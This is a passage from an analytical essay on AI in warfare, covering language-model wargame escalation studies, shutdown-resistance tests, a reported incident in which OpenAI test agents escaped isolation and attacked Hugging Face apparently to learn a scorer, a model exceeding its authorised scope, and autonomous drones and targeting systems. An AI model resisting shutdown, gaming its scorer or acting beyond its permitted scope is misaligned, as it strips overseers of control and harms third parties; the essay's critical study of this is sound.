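In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how much the prompts matter by rerunning the neutral scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. They added fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think privately about de-escalation before it acted. This cut the average escalation score by 57% and the number of nuclear actions from 0.08 per country to none. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the model's output is, cut the score by up to 48%. Providing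 a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

If 50 words can halve a model's aggression, an impatient commander could presumably write 50 words that double it. The test was easier than they intended. They chose Mistral-7B because they expected it to escalate faster than the earlier models, but its average score before any changes was 6.37, compared with 9.78 for GPT-4 and 20.87 for GPT-3.5 in the original experiment. They also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have scored very well.

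### Models and human experts

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with people. They divided 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds into 48 teams. Each team advised the American president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the team decided how the navy should respond to a crowd of Chinese militia boats and what rules to set for a new AI weapon. By the second move, the weapon had misfired and killed some of the militia, and the team planned what to do next. The 21 possible actions did not include nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games for each version of the instructions.

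The newer models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for automated targeting.

The models were much worse at representing disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" in the simulated discussions, whose participants rarely argued. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team did. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when its briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, which was to protect American lives.

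The experts were not a perfect standard either. The researchers gave teams different descriptions of the AI weapon's accuracy and of how well its crew had trained. Neither description significantly changed what the experts recommended, so a model that ignored a weapon's reliability would have resembled the experts in this game, even though it would look reckless.

### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more escalatory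 one.

According to King's College London, players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Payne's figures for each model are somewhat lower because often only one side escalated that far. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Since these figures count accidents, some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidental.

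Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. When a player made a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another. He notes that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

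Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) was typical of the headlines that followed. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* pointed out that the study was more carefully qualified than most of the coverage. Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders expect to die in a nuclear war, while a player in a game only expects to lose. The proper comparison would be with people playing the same game, and Payne's study had no human players. Payne also overstates the findings of Lamparth's study when he says that its models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close to the experts' level of aggression when they simulated a long discussion, and only GPT-4o tended to exceed it.

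Some of the behaviour that Payne attributes to the models also came from their instructions. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it boasted of being unpredictable, but it was partly following its prompt, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. GPT-5.2 responded differently to this prompt and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

### The same model in different games

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision. Each model advises a country with nuclear weapons against one that has none and cannot retaliate. According to the prompt, the leadership expects to win and launching wins immediately. The prompt does not mention victims. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

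GPT-5.2 launched in all 90 of its English runs, including the 30 in which its country was already winning comfortably. When its country was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and none of the Japanese ones. To isolate the effect of the reasoning language, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Claude which language to think in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Telling it to write out its analysis in English was enough to more than double the launch rate. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which is plausible, but he could not inspect the models' training data to check. Most of the other models launched in nearly every run in every language.

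*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger test and found very different results. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, eight models advised a named country and chose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did. Each model chose a nuclear threat more often, in 8% to 22% of its answers.

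| Study | Models | Size of test | Possible moves | Nuclear use | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | 27 | 0–0.21% of actions; about 7% for GPT-4-Base | None |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 3 | 80 games per version | 21 | Not an option | 48 teams |
| Payne | 3 | 21 games | 30 | 95% of games | None |
| Touchent | 9 | 30 runs per model, situation and language | 11 | 0–100% of runs | None |
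| Jensen and colleagues | 8 | About 380,000 answers, including other topics | 5 | Under 2% of answers | None |

GPT-5.2 was tested in the last three of these studies. It used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, all of Touchent's English runs, and fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. Any estimate of its willingness to use nuclear weapons therefore has to specify the test.

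Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and each of the two players made a decision on every turn. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 48% of such games would contain at least one nuclear strike. The decisions were not independent, because each escalation gave the other side a reason to respond.

The menus of options explain some of the remaining difference. Touchent's menu included one move that was certain to win, and his prompt asked for a win, while none of the five moves on Jensen's menu was a winning one. A model choosing at random from those five would pick one of the two nuclear options 40% of the time, and all eight models picked them much less often than that. Menus can also leave out what a model would otherwise suggest. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample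 of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. They also chose it in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation, which the original menu had not allowed.

Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the same menu of answers, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of these questions, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%). The difference does not necessarily show bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines and the models sometimes cited them.

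*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity in a game about sovereignty over Greenland, where all eight models escalated more after a prompt that emphasised coercion. It also reports that Chinese models escalated differently from Western ones, but Jensen's results are a reason not to generalise from this. In Jensen's test, the two most escalatory models, GLM and DeepSeek, were Chinese, but so was the least escalatory, ERNIE.

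*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nobody has a way to verify whether an advanced model in military use will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. These experiments support that claim, since a government could choose the test that gave the answer it wanted. Nobody can verify this about a general either, but a model with bad judgement could be installed in every headquarters at once.

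The simulated crises are weaker evidence of machines escaping control. A model that launches because it was told only to win has roughly followed its instructions. Wiener saw this danger in training machines on war games, and it calls for better instructions at least as much as better off switches.

### Tests of shutdown

Palisade Research, an American non-profit organisation, has tested whether models let people switch them off. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of simple tasks and told them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to finish the tasks, in the most extreme case in 97% of runs. The rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, but some models interfered even when explicitly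 told not to. In 2026 Palisade reported similar behaviour from a language model controlling a robot dog.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, proposed in 2025 that the models' resistance came from ambiguous instructions rather than a drive for self-preservation. The models had been told both to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda reran a version of the test and made clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

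*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some leading models may resist shutdown in some situations, but suggests that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim that some models may resist from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist even when doing so would lead to an existential catastrophe. Interfering with a shutdown to finish some simple tasks is poor evidence for the stronger claim. The model may behave differently when resisting would lead to a catastrophe, and its operators would certainly try harder to stop it.

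If the critics are right, the behaviour is less sinister but still unsafe, because orders in war often conflict. A unit may have orders to hold a bridge at all costs and also to withdraw when headquarters says so, and its officers are expected to know which comes first. If a model has to be told explicitly which order takes priority, someone must foresee every conflict and write a rule for it. As in the off-switch game, a model that is certain its task comes first has no reason to defer to humans.

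### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had suffered a cyberattack between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and acted to contain them. OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, in August. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a short independent investigation the same month.

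The agents were taking part in a test of their hacking ability, and OpenAI had supposedly isolated them. According to METR, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers. This is an inference from what the agents wrote and did, but it fits the theory well, because learning how the scorer works can help a program get the high scores it is rewarded for.

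The incident provides much better evidence than the simulated crises did that AI systems sometimes do what nobody intended, because the target was real and no prompt had asked for the attack. OpenAI did not identify its agents as the probable attackers until a week after the attack had ended, so even a perfect off switch would not have helped Hugging Face. The error was also widespread, since more than half of the agents took part.

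It is less clear that OpenAI lost control of the system as a whole, rather than only of particular decisions. The agents escaped their limits for several days, but the main failure was that nobody was trying to stop them, because nobody knew. The setting was also unusual because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. The incident is more like a live-fire exercise in which shells land outside the range than like office software that starts hacking without being asked.

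In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. It is mildly reassuring that testing found the fault before the public had the model. But the state of the technology is still a concern, since two months after the Hugging Face attack one of the richest AI companies had a model that still went beyond what it was permitted to do.

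### The rogue drone that never flew

The best-known story about a weapon attacking its operator is not true. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites but needed a human operator's permission. He said the drone killed the operator for refusing permission, because its training had rewarded it for destroying sites. When its trainers taught it not to do that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

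The society published a summary of the talk, and in early June newspapers around the world reported that the simulation had taken place. The Air Force denied this. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run such an experiment and would not need to run one to see that the outcome was plausible.

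The drone has the same incentive as the machine that disables its off switch, but the story leaves out details that determine how plausible it is. For a drone to learn this behaviour by trial and error, its trainers would have to include the operator and the tower in the simulation as things it could destroy, and give it points for attacks the operator had forbidden. The drone would also have to attack its own side often enough in training to learn that doing so raised its score. Awarding points only for approved attacks would remove the incentive, because the drone could not get approval from an operator it had killed.

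Trainers make mistakes of this kind, usually in less obvious forms, so the thought experiment is a reasonable warning to them. It became misleading when people treated it as the result of a real test. Many readers already thought that an armed machine would behave this way, and a colonel's account of a test seemed to confirm it. Once he retracted the account, the story no longer provided any evidence, though the argument was as strong as it had been before he spoke.

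### From language models to weapons

An attack drone's image classifier only scores pictures. It has no representation of its own shutdown, its input doesn't show that someone is about to switch the drone off, and its output couldn't prevent that. Training it to match labels didn't reward it for staying on. It can misclassify a tractor as a tank, but it can't resist correction. The shutdown tests therefore provide no evidence about such a classifier. Neither do the simulated crises, because a classifier never has to choose between threatening and attacking. Operators may still be unable to stop a drone, but the cause will be jamming or lack of time.

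The findings apply to armed forces that give general-purpose models planning or command tasks, as American forces have reportedly done with Anthropic's Claude. In planning, the model only advises, so the danger depends on what people do with the advice. An officer who asks a model once will see a single, well-argued recommendation. Asking the same question five times takes little effort and would have exposed disagreement among the answers in 57% of Jensen's escalation questions. Repetition won't catch a model that is consistently wrong, however. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. Jensen and colleagues add that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain version they tested, so an army would have to test the system it uses.

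Command tasks are more dangerous because the model's output takes effect without anyone approving it first. A model that assigns drones to areas and orders them to attack would have goals, unlike a classifier, and weapons, unlike OpenAI's agents. If an order to stop had to reach the drones through the model, they could obey every order they received and still be out of human control. Their operators would need a separate channel for stopping them that the model could neither read nor change.

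## Autonomous and AI-assisted targeting in recent wars

Some weapons now in use appear to have no way to receive an order to stop. In 2026 Ukrainian investigators examined Russian attack drones that carried a camera and a computer but no control antenna. They concluded that one such drone had chosen its own target in an attack that killed three civilians. A case like this counts against autonomous weapons only if the machine chose the target in that attack and the attack caused the harm. Armies seldom publish evidence on either point, so most of what outsiders know comes from wreckage, leaks, and officials of countries at war.

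### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On the evening of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) reported the regional authorities' first count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, but did not mention autonomy.

Seven weeks later The New York Times published an investigation of the strike, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, who believed that nobody had been steering the drone. The Russian news outlet Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), and the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita summarised the findings. The drone, a cheap model called the Molniya ("Lightning"), was flying in a group of about six. Its operators had sent it towards that particular petrol station. As it approached, onboard software apparently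 picked the exact point to hit, probably the propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone descended steeply, failed to get round a neighbouring building, hit the wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

Ukraine says Russia had been testing AI drones around the city since May. sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units first shot down AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, when the Russians were typically launching up to ten at a time. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence minister, then published a picture of a Molniya with only a camera and a computer on board. He warned people that a drone detector would no longer save them, according to Digi24's *O dronă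 rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Such detectors work by picking up radio signals, which this drone did not send.

### What the wreckage proves

The computer was a Jetson Orin, a module that the American company Nvidia sells to students, programmers and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The Times photographed one inside each of two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made them. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Nvidia denied selling the module in Russia but admitted that resellers offer it widely. A Jetson Orin can run an image classifier in flight, so a drone that carries one could recognise a propane tank. But the module could also be used only to keep the drone on course, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so its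 presence does not prove that the drone chose its own target.

The module's contents are better evidence. The Russians had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could read it. They found pictures of the terrain, which would let the drone navigate without satellites, and code that showed which kinds of object the software had learned to recognise and attack. A drone that only follows a route would not need that code. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called it a pre-programmed tool that had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. Even so, the code shows only what the designers wanted the drone to do, not what it did that evening. A log of the camera's images and the classifier's scores would settle that, but none of the accounts mentions one. The experts who interpreted the code are also from a country at war with the drone's makers.

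The missing antenna proves that nobody could steer the drone or call it off by radio. As Rzeczpospolita points out, this does not prove that the drone chose its target, because it might have flown a programmed route to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades. Pilots on both sides also steer some drones without radio, through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone, although investigators would expect to find the spool. The Ukrainians detected no radio signals from any drone in the group, which is further evidence that nobody was steering them by radio but does not show how they were guided to their targets.

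Given the computer, the code and the missing antenna, the most likely explanation is that the drone chose its target autonomously. The flight path is weak evidence, since a drone with slightly wrong coordinates could also have hit the wall next door.

The accounts also disagree about which drone the evidence came from. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reports in *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty* that the fatal drone survived in unexpectedly good condition, with the readable module inside. The Insider says the computers came from the wreckage of other Russian drones. Meduza says investigators examined both the fatal drone and others, but notes that the Times did not show the fatal drone's remains. A drone that has exploded is unlikely to contain a working computer, so some of the evidence probably comes from other drones of the same type. It is reasonable to infer that the fatal drone was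 built the same way, but the conclusion then depends on that inference.

Reports became less cautious as the story spread. Rzeczpospolita quoted Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, as saying that if the findings held up, this would be the first documented case of civilians dying in a Russian attack with such a system. The Insider left out that condition. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) stated the drone's autonomy as fact in its headline, although the article reported it as something experts "believe". While the deaths are certain, it is only probable that the drone chose its target autonomously.

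### What the operators could control

Of the three abilities that make up control, the operators had only some foresight. They knew which petrol station the drone would fly to and what kinds of object it would look for there, but not which object it would pick or that a building would be in its way. They couldn't stop the drone once they had launched it, and they couldn't understand its choice in time because it sent back no pictures. The investigators later worked out what kinds of target it was looking for, but this doesn't explain why it failed to avoid a wall.

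"Fully autonomous" is therefore slightly misleading, because people chose the petrol station and the machine apparently chose a point within it. A lawyer could argue that one petrol station counts as a "specific target group", which would make the drone only semi-autonomous under the American directive. The drone fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon more easily, because a match with a target profile would have determined exactly where and when it struck.

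The case is also weaker than it looks as an example of a machine doing what nobody intended, because most of the danger to civilians came from the operators' choice of target. The drone presumably hit the wall by mistake, but the operators meant to attack a petrol station in a city, where they should have expected civilians. If the drone had reached the propane tanks, it might have killed more people. The strike is still good evidence that armies will use weapons they cannot recall, and that people die in such attacks.

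People in Zaporizhzhia have already put plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that a drone's classifier won't recognise them, and stretched nets over hundreds of kilometres of road. The sheets may protect the tanks, but nobody outside the Russian programme knows what a drone does when it finds nothing on its target list. It might crash, fly on, or attack whatever looks most like a listed target.

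Colonel Serhii Minaev, who commands the city's air defences, thinks the Russians are looking for errors to correct. That is plausible, but a drone without a transmitter cannot send back data on how it failed, so its makers would have to learn from a second drone observing the attack or from whatever the Ukrainians published.

### The V2U and the Kargu-2

Russia's V2U drone had aroused the same suspicion before the Molniya. In April, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found that captured V2Us lacked the components an operator would need to control them, but had enough computing power to recognise targets. As further evidence, Bondar reports that the drones flew where jamming should have disabled them, selected targets independently,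 and seemed to coordinate with one another using visual markings.

C-UAS Hub's *Ukraine reveals AI-guided Russian drone built with foreign components* relays a similar account from Ukrainian military intelligence, which also found a Jetson Orin in the V2U. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* noted in July that no independent source had confirmed the drone's use of AI. Bondar mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but they may all have been wounded rather than killed. If any died, the Zaporizhzhia strike was not the first of its kind.

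Manufacturers' claims are much weaker evidence than wreckage. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that it had ever fielded one, and the Ukrainian soldiers interviewed by CSIS could not confirm any use. Because Russia readily tests unfinished weapons in combat, Bondar infers that the swarm never got beyond a concept.

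The evidence for the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, is thinner still, though in 2021 it became famous as possibly the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. The story came from one paragraph of the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), reprinted in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The paragraph describes an offensive near Tripoli in March 2020, when forces supporting the UN-backed government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It states that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops. It adds that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

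The word "or" leaves open the possibility that ordinary piloted drones carried out every attack the paragraph describes. The sentence about programming explains what the weapon could do but doesn't report that it ever did so. People can operate the Kargu-2 manually or let it run autonomously (KPBS, 2021), so finding one in Libya doesn't show which mode its operators used. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) adds that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

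The panel's job included monitoring an arms embargo, and for that purpose it mattered that someone had brought the weapon into Libya, whichever mode they used it in. The panel also did much of its work during the pandemic, when its members could hardly travel. Journalists used the paragraph to answer a question that the panel had not investigated. The Kargu-2 case shows that by 2020 armies could buy a weapon advertised as autonomous, but it does not establish that the weapon attacked autonomously or killed anyone.

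### Terminal guidance and jamming

Most AI-equipped drones in Ukraine have a more limited capability called terminal guidance, in which a pilot flies the drone by video and picks the target, and software completes the approach. A simple version stores the part of the image the pilot marked, finds the most similar patch in each new frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. The software doesn't need to identify the object as a tank or a tractor, because the pilot has already chosen it. The drone can still steer toward the wrong vehicle if smoke hides the target and another vehicle is the closest match in the next frame.

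In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a Washington research group, judged that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target. According to Meduza, terminal guidance was still the only large-scale use of machine vision when the Times published its investigation in August 2026.

Pilots want this help because the radio link tends to fail just before impact. As the drone comes down, trees and buildings block the signal, and soldiers often place jammers close to whatever they are protecting. If the link fails 400 metres from the target and the drone is flying at 100 kilometres an hour, it will fly the last 14 seconds alone. A person has chosen the target, but if an ambulance stops beside it in those 14 seconds, the pilot cannot call off the attack and may not see the ambulance.

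The military benefit may be large. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar says that one or two AI-assisted drones per target can often achieve an objective for which pilots would otherwise need eight or nine. These figures don't measure how often drones hit the wrong thing.

Each improvement in jamming gives designers a reason to make drones less dependent on the radio link. Software can take over if the enemy jams the last few hundred metres, and the drone can compare the ground with stored pictures if the enemy jams satellite navigation. If jamming cuts the video before the pilot has seen any target, only software can choose one. Beskrestnov expects this to happen on both sides. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he predicts that electronic warfare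 will eventually make satellite navigation impossible across all of Russia, as it has in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian long-range drones will need another way to find their targets. An operator could then give a drone a direction and tell it to attack the first object of a certain type that it detects, such as a warehouse. Gwara Media also reports that Russia used V2Us against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

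Designers could in principle keep a small receiver on the drone just for an order to abort. A receiver adds little weight and emits no signal that a detector could pick up. But a jammer strong enough to block steering will usually block the abort order too, so the designers must decide what the drone does when it receives no signal. If it aborts by default, anyone with a jammer can defeat it. An army that built the drone to get past jammers will therefore almost certainly make it attack by default, which leaves operators unable to recall it whenever the jamming works.

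Jamming therefore pushes armies towards weapons they cannot recall, even if their commanders would prefer to keep people in charge, but armies have other options. Optical fibre keeps a pilot in control and nobody can jam it, although it limits the drone's range and can snag or break. A timer can also limit how long a weapon operates without needing a link.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction as Russia. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently its defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had tested systems that select their own targets in attacks on fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said that no civilians had died, which is encouraging but means little without the number of attacks. If a system killed a civilian in one attack out of ten, it would still have about a 12% chance of killing none in 20 attacks.

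### The Gospel and Lavender

The reporting on Israel's war in Gaza concerns decision-support systems, so human control depends on how carefully people check each recommendation. The Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call described two systems. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender scores individuals on how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The military has acknowledged The Gospel and its purpose. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in a 2023 interview that a machine had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021 and that the military attacked half of them. Previously, he said, the military had found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. Software removed this unplanned limit on the number of targets, which had given analysts about a week for each one. At 100 a day, an army needs many more reviewers or much shorter reviews.

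Most of what is known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 for an article published in April 2024. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The military approved the list for general use after checking a sample of several hundred by hand and finding that about 90% of them had links to an armed group. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

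The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to the military, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians in each strike. The officers' account and the military's could both describe a database that ranks people by their connections. The officers had direct knowledge and broadly agreed with one another, but readers cannot verify their identities, and the military has not released the system's records.

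If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had no real link to an armed group. Nobody has published how many people on the list Israel attacked, so this figure can't be treated as the number it killed by mistake. The error rate also depends on what the checkers counted as a link. For example, a police officer or civil defence worker might count as an error only under a strict definition.

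Commanders set the 20-second limit, whereas a ship under attack has a deadline set by the incoming missile. A reviewer who checks only whether the target is a man will notice when the software has marked a woman, but will miss nearly every other error. Automation bias would make this worse, but even a sceptical reviewer could check little in 20 seconds.

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the military allowed strikes that would kill 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, often at his home at night. If so, a perfectly accurate target list would not have saved those families. People set the limit on civilian deaths, and the software only made it possible to apply that limit thousands of times.

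### AI tools in the war with Iran

American forces used AI much more openly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using various AI tools to sift large amounts of data. He said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

The evidence on particular tools is weaker and comes mostly from unnamed officials. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. The Washington Post reported that Claude was used within Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, and that together they suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. ČT24 tentatively links the war to a public dispute in which Anthropic refused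 to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but that refusal isn't evidence of how the military used Claude.

None of this shows what any system contributed to a given strike. Software might suggest a target that analysts had already chosen, move a known target higher on a list, or find one that nobody would have found without it. The strike depended on the machine only in the last case. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the system's log, the time each person saw the recommendation, and a record of what else they looked at.

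The deadliest known mistake of the war came on its first day, when a missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian officials said it had killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Many commentators suspected that AI was involved. In March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had worked from outdated intelligence about a building that had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. An analyst could have made the same mistake without software. Software could also have passed the old information along faster and made it look more reliable, but the reported finding does not establish that it did.

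In a joint statement quoted by ČT24, Amnesty International and the digital rights group Access Now object to using language models to generate and rank targets, citing unreliable input data among other reasons. The Minab case supports their concern about data whether or not a model was involved, but it is not evidence that a model chose the school.

### What field evidence cannot supply

Sudan's civil war shows why drone deaths alone are not evidence of autonomy. Both sides have used drones heavily, and in September 2025 a drone hit a mosque in the besieged city of El Fasher during dawn prayers, killing more than 70 people. A pilot can steer a drone into a mosque, or the drone can fly to programmed coordinates, so the death toll does not establish who or what chose the target.

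The cases in this table all have better evidence than that, but few have good evidence in both columns.

| Case | Did software choose the target? | Did it cause deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Not established; the weapon may have been able to | Not established |
| V2U, Ukraine | Likely, from wreckage and behaviour | Civilian casualties reported, but deaths unclear |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Probable, from code and wreckage | Yes, three |
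| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Yes, according to a former minister | No civilian deaths, according to the same person |
| Terminal guidance, Ukraine | No, a pilot chose it | Yes, but a person chose the targets |
| Lavender, Gaza | Officers say it nominated people; the military denies it | Many deaths in the war, but the number due to Lavender is unknown |
| Claude and Maven, Iran, 2026 | Press reports say they suggested targets | Many deaths in the war, but the number due to the software is unknown |

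Nobody outside the armed forces knows how often they have used autonomous weapons. On 9 July, three days after the Zaporizhzhia strike, another drone hit a petrol station in the same city, killing one person and wounding three. RegioNews' *Россияне атаковали АЗС в Запорожье с помощью дрона* (2026) does not mention how the drone was guided. It may have been another Molniya with a camera and a computer, or a pilot may have flown it. Investigators can tell only if they recover enough wreckage, and drones that failed to explode or were shot down leave the most. A sample of recovered drones will therefore overrepresent failed attacks.

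Calculating an error rate requires knowing what the operators intended to hit, as well as the number of attacks. A drone strike on a petrol station is an unintended engagement if the software was meant to find an army fuel truck, but if it was trained to target petrol stations, it worked correctly, however bad the result. An investigator can read the list of targets on a captured computer, but cannot usually tell from a crater what the drone's camera recorded or which score passed the threshold. The Russian military could estimate the rate by combining its launch records with video of the results, but it has no reason to publish them.

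Field evidence is weakest on whether autonomous weapons endanger civilians more than weapons under human control. A fair comparison would need similar drones, with and without pilots, sent against similar targets under similar jamming, and war doesn't produce such pairs. Commanders will tend to send autonomous drones where jamming is worst, so these drones may fail more often only because their missions are harder. Weapons under human control have also endangered civilians. RegioNews reported in early July that Russians had deliberately hit a car carrying civilians in the Donetsk region with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers by video. The pilot could presumably see the car and could have turned away.

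## Arguments for and against requiring human control of force

If the report from the Donetsk region is right, the pilot who hit a civilian car had full control of the drone and used it to attack civilians. Human control therefore does not protect civilians by itself. People who want to require it have to show either that it would reduce wrongful attacks overall or that killing without it is wrong whatever the results. Either argument could connect the claim that people can lose control of a weapon's decisions to the conclusion that they should not delegate force to it.

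### Meaningful human control

Much of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013). The British campaign group had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots the year before, and it based the ban on a broader rule that people must keep each individual attack under such control. "Meaningful" excludes control that exists only on paper. Article 36 (2015) told British members of parliament that control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described would probably fail this test.

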